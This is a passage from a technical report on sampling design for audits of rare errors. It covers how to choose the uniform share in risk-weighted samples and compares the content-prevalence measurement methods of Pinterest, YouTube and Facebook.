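The auditor calculates this for a range of shares and picks the share that gives the lowest value. Last year's audit can serve as the pilot if its weights are on file. Li and colleagues, in a 2013 paper on two-stage sampling, call it natural to choose mixture proportions from a pilot this way.

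This method is unreliable because correct decisions add nothing to the sum. Suppose the pilot includes 200 low-risk reviews, along with enough high-risk ones to estimate that group's error rate accurately. In 67% of pilots, the low-risk reviews find no errors. The predicted variance then comes entirely from the high-risk group and rises with λ, so the method gives a share of zero. In the remaining pilots, it gives about 0.8 or more. The true optimum is 0.7, and the method almost never gives a share near it.

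Hesterberg warns of a more extreme version of the problem. If an analyst uses a sample to search over a very flexible class of designs with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the design with the lowest estimated variance puts all the sampling on observations already in the sample. In an audit, the reviewers would recheck only the decisions they had already found to be wrong. Restricting the search to a single number, λ, avoids this result but doesn't help when one group has no errors in the pilot.

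A simple repair is to add half an error to the low-risk count. A clean pilot of 200 would then give an assumed low-risk rate of 0.25% and a share of about 0.73, and a pilot with one error would give a share of about 0.84. These values are sensible, but they depend heavily on the added half error. After only 50 clean reviews, the same repair would give an assumed rate of 1% and a share of 0.86. The auditor is in effect choosing λ from an assumption about the low-risk error rate, and it may be better to state that assumption openly.

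### Working back from the errors that must be found

An organisation can instead ask how high the low-risk error rate would have to be before it would want to know. Call this rate p. If the rate really is p, all n_L low-risk reviews are clean with probability

(1 − p)^n_L.

For this to be at most 5%, n_L must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. The uniform part of the mixture supplies about λ × n × N_L/N low-risk reviews, where N_L is the number of low-risk decisions. Setting this equal to 3/p gives

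λ = 3 / (p × n × N_L/N).

In the running example, n × N_L/N is 950. To find at least one error in 95% of audits when 1% of low-risk decisions are wrong, λ has to be about 0.32. The risk-based part also adds a few low-risk reviews, and counting them lowers the required λ to 0.28. For an error rate of 0.5%, the formula without those extra reviews gives 0.63.

For the actual rate of 0.2%, the formula gives a uniform share of 1.58, which is impossible. Finding errors that rare in 95% of audits takes about 1,500 low-risk reviews, and the organisation has only 1,000 reviews in total. The formula is useful here because it shows before the audit that the budget is too small, whatever the allocation. If the organisation audits every month, it can combine the results. A share of 0.1 gives 140 low-risk reviews a month and would reach 1,500 in about eleven months, although a problem could then go unnoticed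 for most of a year.

The same calculation gives the exact upper limit after a clean audit. If an auditor sets λ so that an error rate of 1% would rarely go undetected, and the low-risk reviews find no errors, the auditor can report that the rate is probably below 1%. The rule requires only a judgement about harm, not a pilot or an estimate of the low-risk error rate. One per cent of the low-risk group is 950 wrong decisions, a figure most organisations could at least discuss.

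However, finding one error does not show that the rate has risen. With 320 low-risk reviews, 47% of audits would find at least one error even at the normal rate of 0.2%. If the organisation raised an alarm only after three errors, fewer than 3% of audits would give a false alarm, but it would detect a rise to 1% only 62% of the time. With 680 low-risk reviews and an alarm after four errors, 5% of audits would give a false alarm, and the organisation would detect the rise 91% of the time. An organisation that has to act on a single audit therefore needs a larger uniform share than the formula suggests.

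### Robust active sampling

Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied two-stage sampling, present the most developed method for choosing the share automatically in their 2025 paper on robust sampling. They use survey and text data in which a model predicts every answer and people label some of the cases. Plain "active" sampling picks the cases where the model is most uncertain. The estimators here and in the next subsection also use the model's predictions for cases that nobody checks, but an audit can use the selection probabilities without the predictions.

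The method starts with a path of selection rules from the active rule to the uniform one, all with the same expected number of labels. The path is linear for the ordinary mixture and geometric for the geometric mixture. With only two risk groups, both paths pass through the same designs at different values of λ. The best design in the running example is at λ = 0.70 on the linear path and 0.63 on the geometric one.

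The paths differ much more when some scores are close to zero. If the risk-based rule gave one low-risk decision a one-in-a-million chance of review, that decision's weight would be about 32,000 on the geometric path with λ at 0.3, compared with a limit of 333 on the linear path.

To choose a point on the path, the method minimises an estimate of the variance. Write êᵢ² for the estimated squared gap between the model's prediction and the true answer in case i, which averages p(1 − p) for a correct probability p. The part of the variance that depends on the design is proportional to

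Σ êᵢ²/πᵢ, with the sum running over all cases.

The researchers try a grid of λ values and keep the one with the lowest sum. They estimate the gaps from past data or from a "burn-in" period in which people label every case. The burn-in labels count towards the budget.

The criterion does not account for errors in the estimated gaps. If the active rule already follows the square-root rule, calculated from the same estimates, the best λ under this criterion is always zero, because that rule is by definition optimal when the estimates are right.

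The second step therefore allows for mistakes in the estimates. It adds an unknown error εᵢ to each êᵢ², limits the square root of the summed squares of these errors to a constant c, and picks the λ that does best against the most harmful set of errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the worst case directly, and the quantity to minimise becomes

Σ êᵢ²/πᵢ + c × √(Σ 1/πᵢ²).

The new term grows when any weight is large, and for a fixed number of reviews it is smallest under uniform sampling, so a larger c moves the design towards uniform.

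In the running example, suppose the estimated gap is set to zero for every low-risk decision after a clean pilot. Without the guard, λ is then zero. With c at 0.062, 0.62 and 6.2, λ is about 0.39, 0.70 and 0.91, respectively. Those are also the best shares if about 0.02%, 0.2% and 2% of low-risk decisions are wrong, so choosing c in this example is the same as assuming a low-risk error rate.

Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out parts of the labelled data. This can work when the data contain plenty of model mistakes. But if an audit's burn-in finds no low-risk errors, the held-out data contain none either, so cross-validation cannot show that c should be larger. They acknowledge that their procedure is sensitive to the choice of c and can end up too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

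### When is the mixture never worse?

The main theorem in the robust-sampling paper states that, in large samples, the estimate's variance is no higher than it would be under either the active rule or uniform sampling. Both rules are end points of the path, so the best point on the path can't be worse than either. That point is hard to find from data, however, and the theorem holds only if the chosen λ approaches the best one as the sample grows.

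An appendix gives sufficient conditions: the estimated gaps approach the true ones and stay below some fixed limit; every selection probability along the path, including at the unmixed end, stays above some positive minimum; and there is a single best λ. The researchers prove that the linear and geometric paths each have a single best λ unless the active rule is already uniform.

The same calculations show when risk-based selection helps. On the linear path, the best λ is below 1 whenever the risk-based rule gives more reviews than average to cases with larger squared gaps. If the scores are unrelated to the gaps, pure uniform sampling is best.

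In audits of rare errors, the first condition is the least likely to hold. The estimated gap in the low-risk group can't be close to the true one until the auditor has seen a fair number of low-risk errors. Even with the best allocation for measurement, each audit finds only 1.4 of them, so it would take years to collect the large samples the theorem requires.

The evidence for smaller samples comes from experiments. The first used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. With a model trained on few responses, active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and its precision varied much more from trial to trial. The robust method was more precise than both. The second experiment varied the length of the burn-in. Active sampling again did worse than uniform sampling after a short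 burn-in, but did better after a long one. The robust method matched or beat both throughout. The chosen λ fell as the burn-in grew, because the estimates of the gaps improved.

The results were similar for US census data on age and income. Three further tests used texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled, along with its stated confidence in each label. The tasks were to estimate the share of news articles that lean right, the share of headlines that contain misinformation, and the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems. The model was often overconfident, so some texts had a tiny chance of selection and the active estimates were unstable. The researchers report that the robust method was "essentially never worse" than either alternative.

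An artificial example in the paper had 7,000 cases and a budget of 1,400 labels. The estimated error was half the true size in one region and about a quarter too large in the rest.

| Method | Equivalent number of uniformly sampled labels |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 |
| Active | 1,213 |
| Robust | 1,491 |
| Robust, guarding only the underestimated region | 1,495 |

Active sampling lost 13% and the robust method gained 6.5%. Giving the method information about where the estimates were too low added almost nothing. These gains are modest, but the estimates were only mildly wrong, whereas in an audit a score can understate the chance of an error by a factor of a hundred.

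All of these tasks also measure things that are probably far more common than one in 500. They are good evidence that choosing λ from data works better than trusting a model's uncertainty scores, but they don't test the case where the labelled data contain no errors from the group that matters.

### Better selection rules need less uniform sampling

Zrnic and Candès's earlier method used a fixed linear mixture. They chose the uniform share that minimised the estimated variance on past data, or used 0.5 when they had none. Li and colleagues, who include both of them, point out that a default share is not guaranteed to beat either uniform or active sampling. In the running example, the default would give a standard error of 0.207 points, only 6% above the minimum, but the audit would catch 101 errors instead of 190.

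Another approach is to improve the selection rule so that it needs little mixing. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* describes a method that turns uncertainty scores into selection probabilities through a smooth curve. OPAL finds the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget, rather than making the probability proportional to the score. The curve has only a few adjustable parameters, so one badly wrong score has limited influence on its shape.

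A simulation in the paper compared how much uniform sampling the two kinds of rule needed to estimate an odds ratio between two groups. For each of 20 budgets, ranging from 1% to 20% of the cases, the researchers used a labelled pilot to find the uniform share that made the estimate least variable. The median share was 0.75 for the rule proportional to uncertainty and about 0.05 for OPAL, whose share was 0.1 or less at 17 of the 20 budgets.

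The running example has the same pattern. The concentrated design needs a uniform share of 0.7 to reach its lowest standard error, while the square-root rule with correct error rates needs no uniform share. When the best uniform share is high, this is partly because the original rule is poorly suited to measurement. Many organisations can't simply replace that rule, though, because they chose it to catch errors.

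The OPAL researchers describe their tuning as a diagnostic, because a small or unrepresentative pilot may give a share that doesn't suit the real data. Minimising variance in a simulation is also a different goal from limiting the weights. OPAL's formula keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 but sets no minimum above zero. A uniform share of 0.05 would set such a minimum, but in the running example it would still allow weights of up to 2,000, slightly more than the largest weight in the concentrated design. An auditor who fears that a few scores are badly wrong needs a larger share than the one that minimises the estimated variance.

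### Letting the share shrink

If the risk-based rule improves as reviews accumulate, the auditor may want to reduce the uniform share over time. The variance bound in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* suggests how quickly. Apart from constants, it has the form

A/λ + λ/(1 − λ),

where A is proportional to the square root of the learned rule's squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ/(1 − λ) = √A. If A is 1, the best share is 0.5. If A is 0.01, it is 0.09, but for A to fall that far, the squared error has to fall by a factor of 10,000. This is only an upper bound, so it can't supply an actual share for an audit. It does suggest that the share should fall much more slowly than the rule's error.

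Delyon and Portier (2019), in *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, study a simulation method that mixes a broad "safe" distribution with a targeted one that it learns as it runs. They prove that if the safe share falls to zero slowly enough, the final estimate is as precise in large samples as if the simulation had used the ideal distribution from the start. If the share falls too fast, the method is likely to miss important regions, because it learns only from points it has already sampled.

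Their own schedule is cautious. In a run of 200,000 draws, the first 10,000 all come from the safe distribution, as do half of the next 10,000. In a four-dimensional problem, the share then drops to about 0.22 and is still about 0.17 at the end. They add that a small constant share is fine in many cases, since it only makes the final estimate slightly less precise.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also starts with broad sampling and gradually shifts towards the targeted distribution. It makes this shift because relying fully on the broad distribution would greatly reduce the effective sample size.

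A simulation has a fixed target, but the errors of a decision system can change when the organisation updates the model, when the rules for a benefit change, or when fraudsters find a new method. Zrnic and Candès also describe a version of their method that updates the model and the selection rule after each batch of labels. Its confidence intervals assume that both eventually stabilise, and an audit of a changing system may never meet that condition. Each month's Horvitz-Thompson estimate would still be unbiased, but it could be very imprecise.

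Suppose the organisation in the running example had reduced λ to 0.05 after a quiet year, and a model update then raised the low-risk error rate from 0.2% to 1%. The standard error would be 0.97 points, compared with 0.43 at a share of 0.5. With 95 low-risk reviews a month, the organisation would need four months for a 95% chance of finding a low-risk error. At a share of 0.3, one month would be enough. The small share would also slow any method that raises λ in response to errors, because reviewers would find so few.

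A shrinking share therefore needs a lower limit, and the detection formula is a reasonable way to set one. The organisation can also raise the share for a few months whenever it deploys a new model, as Delyon and Portier do at the start of a run. For unannounced changes, such as a new kind of fraud, it has to rely on the share already in place.

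## How has risk-weighted sampling behaved in daily use?

For more than a year, Pinterest has drawn a risk-weighted sample every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that ignore the risk scores. But the company's simulations show that a selection rule can find many more violations and still give a much worse estimate. YouTube and Facebook have published similar designs, with different protection against extreme weights.

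### Pinterest's selection rule

Every item that someone viewed that day gets a priority:

priority = impressions^ν × (score^γ + ε).

Impressions are views, and the score comes from the platform's safety models. An item's chance of being picked on a single draw is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. (Dobi and colleagues call the priority a weight, but an item with a high priority has a low weight in the estimate.)

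The exponent γ sets how strongly selection favours high scores. At γ = 0 the scores don't matter, at γ = 1 an item with twice the score is about twice as likely to be picked, and at γ = 2 it is about four times as likely. The floor ε keeps an item's chance of being picked above zero even when its score is zero. The exponent ν works the same way as γ, but for views. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. Because the estimate also counts views, the views then cancel out, and the weight of a sampled view depends only on its score.

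If the scores in the running example equalled the two groups' true error rates, high-risk decisions would have 100^γ times the review rate of low-risk ones. Setting γ to 0.5 would give close to the best design for measurement, and setting it to about 1.28 would reproduce the concentrated design. At γ = 2, only about two of the 1,000 reviews would go to low-risk decisions.

The platform has tens of millions of items each day, so the system samples them in one pass. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/priority, and keeps the items with the smallest results. It also stores the cutoff so that it can later approximate each item's inclusion probability. New items without a score get the day's median score, which is sensible because a default of zero would leave them almost no chance of being sampled. A language model then labels the sampled items, and people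 check some of its labels.

### Finding more violations can make the estimate worse

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times what it would have been with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues don't report how much narrower the production intervals became, but they simulated the effect with 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of them violations. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value of γ. The table gives their results, except for the 5%, which is calculated here from the simulation's settings.

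| γ | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval (γ = 1 is 1) | Kish effective sample size, share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.85 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | about 5% | about 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | about 1% |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrows the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4 the sample has forty times as many violations as at γ = 0, yet the interval is wider than if the scores had been ignored. The production figures show that the system is good at finding violations, but they aren't enough to determine how precise its estimates are.

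The collapse follows from the simulation's settings. At γ = 4, a view of an item with a score near zero has about 11,500 times its weight under uniform sampling of views. With 10,000 draws, one such view would count as more views than the whole simulated platform had. Most samples contain no such view. The ratio estimator then underestimates the total number of views, so its estimate tends to be too high. The average estimate at γ = 4 was 7.5% above the true value.

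Even the Kish figure of 1% is too high. These settings imply a long-run figure of about 0.1%, but a typical sample gives a higher one because it misses the items with the largest weights.

Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above a target. For each new policy, they first run a pilot of a few days at both γ = 0 and γ = 1. This seems safer than copying their best value, because the right γ depends on how the scores relate to the chance of a violation. If scores are true probabilities, the square-root rule corresponds to a γ of 0.5. In the simulation, the chance of a violation rises much faster than the score, roughly with its 4.5th power at the low end, so a γ above 2 would suit those scores if something else limited the weights.

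### Why the floor hardly limits the weights

Pinterest's formula is already a defensive mixture when ν is 1. Adding ε to every score is the same as giving part of the sample to uniform sampling of views, with a share of

λ = ε / (average of score^γ + ε),

where the average runs over all views. The simulation uses a floor of 0.000001, and the average score is about 0.2. The uniform share at γ = 1 is therefore about 0.0005%, or one draw in 200,000. A sample of 10,000 would usually contain no uniform draws at all. The floor makes every item selectable, but it allows weights up to 200,000 times as large as under uniform sampling. A uniform share of 10% would allow ten times.

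Drawing 10% of the sample uniformly would have greatly improved the worst design in the table, γ = 4, where that share corresponds to a floor of about 0.0013. By the usual large-sample formula, the interval would be roughly 45% narrower than at γ = 1, instead of 2.9 times as wide, and 18% of the sample would still be violations. This calculation relies on the simulation's very good scores, so Pinterest shouldn't expect the same gain in production.

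The paper doesn't give the value of the floor used in production. It recommends a small value below the lowest observed score, but at γ = 1 such a floor reduces the largest weight by less than half. An organisation that wants the floor to protect its estimate should choose λ first and calculate ε from it.

### When the score model decays

Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated scores worse at separating violations from other items, while keeping γ at 1.

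| Scores | Bias, relative to the true rate | Interval width | Kish share | Violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2% | 1 | 43% | 1.9% |
| Moderately degraded | 0.0% | 1.27 | 43% | 1.2% |
| Severely degraded | +0.2% | 1.63 | 49% | 0.8% |

The estimates stayed unbiased, as expected from the proof, but the intervals widened by 27% and 63%. Kish's effective sample size did not reveal the problem and even rose slightly in the worst case, because it depends on the weights of all sampled items, and nearly all of these were harmless items whose weights changed little. The number of violations in the sample fell by more than half, so that count was the better warning sign here.

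Even severely degraded scores gave a narrower interval than no scores at all, but the test leaves out the most dangerous kind of decay, in which many violations get very low scores and are rarely reviewed. With the original scores, fewer than one of the roughly 1,500 simulated violations would be expected to score below 0.2, although more than half of the harmless items do. Severe degradation puts about 8% of violations below 0.2 but only 0.3% below 0.05. In the running example, by contrast, 16% of the errors are in a group that the concentrated design reviews 361 times less often than the other. A new kind of violation that the safety models don't recognise could similarly fall among rarely reviewed items.

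### Days dominated by a few violations

Pinterest's dashboards show the Kish effective sample size, the share of violations in the sample and the width of the interval. When the company updates the score model, it compares estimates from samples based on the old and new scores, and sometimes from a sample drawn without using scores. The estimates should agree within their margins of error. So far, they have differed mostly in the width of their intervals.

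The system also calculates how much each sampled item contributes to the estimate and flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate it. If the weekly average moves enough to trigger an alert, the language model relabels the same items, and policy experts examine the most influential violations before anyone accepts the change as real. When popular violations keep appearing on consecutive days, the experts decide whether each is a labelling mistake, a new threat or a case the policy doesn't clearly cover.

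Rechecking influential violations leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids the bias that trimming adds. But it can lower an estimate and never raise it, because it misses heavily weighted violations that the model labelled harmless. Pinterest partly covers this gap by sending a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers. An organisation could also recheck a few of the most heavily weighted items that the model labelled harmless.

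Pinterest also uses the bootstrap to calculate its intervals, redrawing the day's sample from itself many times and measuring how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap handles uneven weights better than the plain formula, but it can't produce a violation that the sample doesn't contain. Facebook ran into this problem because, on many days, its labellers found no violations of the rarer policies. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which had about 1,000 labels a day for each of hundreds of policies.

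For a policy that 3 in 10,000 items broke, the bootstrap's upper limit was far too low with 20,000 labels or fewer. Torabi and colleagues replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian method that sorts items into score buckets and adds fractions of an imaginary violation and an imaginary harmless item to each bucket. The Bayesian method tended to overestimate with small samples, but its upper limit was about right above 20,000 labels. For a second policy, which 26 in 10,000 items broke, their methods needed 50,000 labels and the bootstrap needed at least 100,000.

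In the running example, this method would add half an error and half a correct decision to each group. If an audit found 190 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, the method's upper limit would be about 4.5%, compared with 1.1% for the usual interval and 7.9% for the exact limits by group. Facebook had used the method for nearly a year. For rare violations, it reported the upper limit to regulators instead of a central estimate.

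### How weights magnify wrong labels

Weights magnify false alarms as much as real errors. If reviewers in the running example wrongly flag 1% of correct decisions, the 50 low-risk reviews in the concentrated design would produce an average of 0.5 false errors per audit, compared with 0.1 real ones. About 39% of audits would contain at least one false low-risk error, and each such error would add 1.9 percentage points to the estimate. A jump in the estimate would therefore usually come from a labelling mistake.

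Drawing 30% of the sample uniformly would reduce each jump to 0.3 points, but jumps would happen more often, so the average estimate would still be about 2.2%.

If θ is the true rate, r the share of violations that the labeller catches and f the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, the measured rate is on average

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate f affects the measured rate far more than r, the share of violations caught. If 0.1% of views are violations, the labeller catches 90% of them, and f is also 0.1%, then the measured rate is 90% too high. Missing another 10% of violations would lower it by only 10% of the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the language model mainly to avoid false alarms.

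An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

However, the rates must describe the whole population. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct high-risk decisions, which are harder to judge, and 0.1% of correct low-risk ones. They would flag about 4.7% of the correct decisions in the concentrated design's sample, but about 0.3% of the correct decisions among all 100,000. The audit's estimated error rate would average 1.49%. Using 0.3% in the formula recovers the true rate of 1.19%, while using 4.7% gives a negative error rate. Pinterest avoids this mistake by drawing its label checks with the same probabilities as the main sample and weighting them in the same way.

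The correction adds uncertainty because a small f is hard to measure. Even with equal weights, it would take about 2,500 correct decisions without a false flag to show that f is below 0.12%, a tenth of the running example's error rate. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected estimate internally and monitors both error rates. It applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labelling bias is nearly large enough to look like a real trend.

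Changes in labelling can also create a false trend. On Instagram, the measured share of views of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the increase came from changes to reviewer training and workflows. Switching the language model used for labelling could also move the estimate with no change in what people saw. In one of Pinterest's tests, the share of violations caught differed by 18 percentage points between two leading models of the time.

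### Other published designs

Facebook's *ml_sampler*, a software package the company archived in 2021, samples items in proportion to a model's score. According to its documentation, this gives the narrowest intervals when the model is good but a higher variance when the model gets worse. The package also offers a safer compromise, which spreads the sample roughly evenly across the range of scores. In the running example, this option would assign 500 reviews to each group and give a standard error of 0.21 points, about a third of the concentrated design's.

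The package's example code shows that a floor can be too low to get low-scoring items into the sample. It draws random scores, about half of them negative, and raises any below 0.001 to 0.001. The other half average about 8. If selection follows the scores and views as described, a sample of 3,000 would contain, on average, only about 0.4 items from the floored half. This does no harm in the example because its formula makes violations among those items practically impossible. A user who copied the floor into a real audit couldn't rule out such violations.

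YouTube's design produces much less extreme weights. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, an assessment that Google paid for, describes five groups of views, four based on risk scores and one for videos without a score. YouTube divided its daily reviews among these groups using violation rates from the previous 90 days. In Barnett's invented but realistic population, the lowest-risk group has 80% of views and a violation rate of 0.05%, and the highest-risk group has 1% of views and a violation rate of 5%. Of 4,000 daily reviews, YouTube's method gives 2,098 to the lowest-risk group and 256 to the highest-risk group. The highest-risk group's violation rate is 100 times the lowest-risk group's, but its views are reviewed at only about ten times the rate, as the square-root rule implies.

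The largest weight is only about 1.5 times what it would be under uniform sampling, but the gain in precision is also modest, with a standard error of 0.054 points instead of 0.071. YouTube can accept this trade-off because it samples to measure violations and has other systems for catching them.

YouTube sets the allocation from past results, so a group whose samples contain no violations could later get too few reviews, but the volume of reviews makes this unlikely. Over 90 days, reviewers in this example would check about 189,000 items from the lowest-risk group and find about 94 violations, enough to estimate the group's violation rate well.

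*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) discusses the same YouTube problem from inside Google. It recommends a defensive mixture with a uniform share in Hesterberg's range of 0.1 to 0.5, partly because bad actors may learn to get low scores. Liu reports that risk-based sampling, with estimates calculated group by group, more than tripled the number of violations in YouTube's samples and narrowed the intervals by over 30%. This is better evidence than Pinterest's production figures because it also covers precision, but the post doesn't give the uniform share YouTube used.

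Liu also describes a problem with unfinished reviews. If reviewers start with the highest scores to remove bad videos quickly, the missing verdicts will mostly be for low-risk videos. Dividing the weighted sum by the number of finished reviews can then bias the estimate. Calculating a rate for each score group from its finished reviews, and then averaging the rates weighted by group size, avoids this bias if the unreviewed videos resemble the reviewed ones in their group.

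Governments sometimes fix the uniform share by law. European Union rules for farm payments have required inspectors to choose 20% to 25% of the minimum number of on-the-spot checks at random and most of the rest by risk analysis. They also required a yearly comparison of the two samples to see whether the risk analysis worked. In the running example, pooling the two samples with a uniform share in that range would reduce the largest weight from 1,900 to between 345 and 413, and the standard error to between 0.26 and 0.29 points.

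### What outsiders can't check

Pinterest keeps its violation rates and the quality of its risk scores confidential. Without the rates, readers can't tell how much false alarms distort the estimate. A false-alarm rate f of 0.1% would nearly double the measured rate if the true rate were 0.1%, but raise it by only about a tenth if the true rate were 1%. The paper also omits the production weights and how many violations come from items with low scores, so outsiders can't judge how often a single item dominates the estimate.

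The relative figures allow a rough estimate of how common violations are in one policy area. Pinterest says it can detect a 5% change there from one week to the next with 10,000 labels a day. By the paper's planning formula, that takes at least about 900 violations in each day's sample. Risk-based selection raised the share of violations 10.8 times in that area, so violations would make up roughly 0.8% of views or more. If so, this area is a much easier test than errors that affect one low-risk decision in 500. The real rate could differ because the published settings are only representative.

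YouTube's absolute figures allow a better check. YouTube put the share of views that broke its rules at 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Barnett's daily standard error of 0.054 points, averaged over 91 days, gives a margin of 0.011 points, so the published precision is consistent with the described design. Barnett's conclusion mistakenly gives the rate as about 0.01%. YouTube may have changed the design since then, because according to Google's *Transparency Report* it keeps improving the method.

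Meta publishes absolute rates as well. According to *Prevalence*, Meta samples some kinds of content more heavily where violations are more likely, and gives only an upper limit when it finds too few violations for a precise estimate. Of all these programmes' measures, Meta's measure of wrongful removals is the closest to an audit of automated decisions. However, Meta's *Precision* gives no sample sizes, selection probabilities or weights for this measure, so readers can't tell whether a few heavily weighted removals could swing the result.
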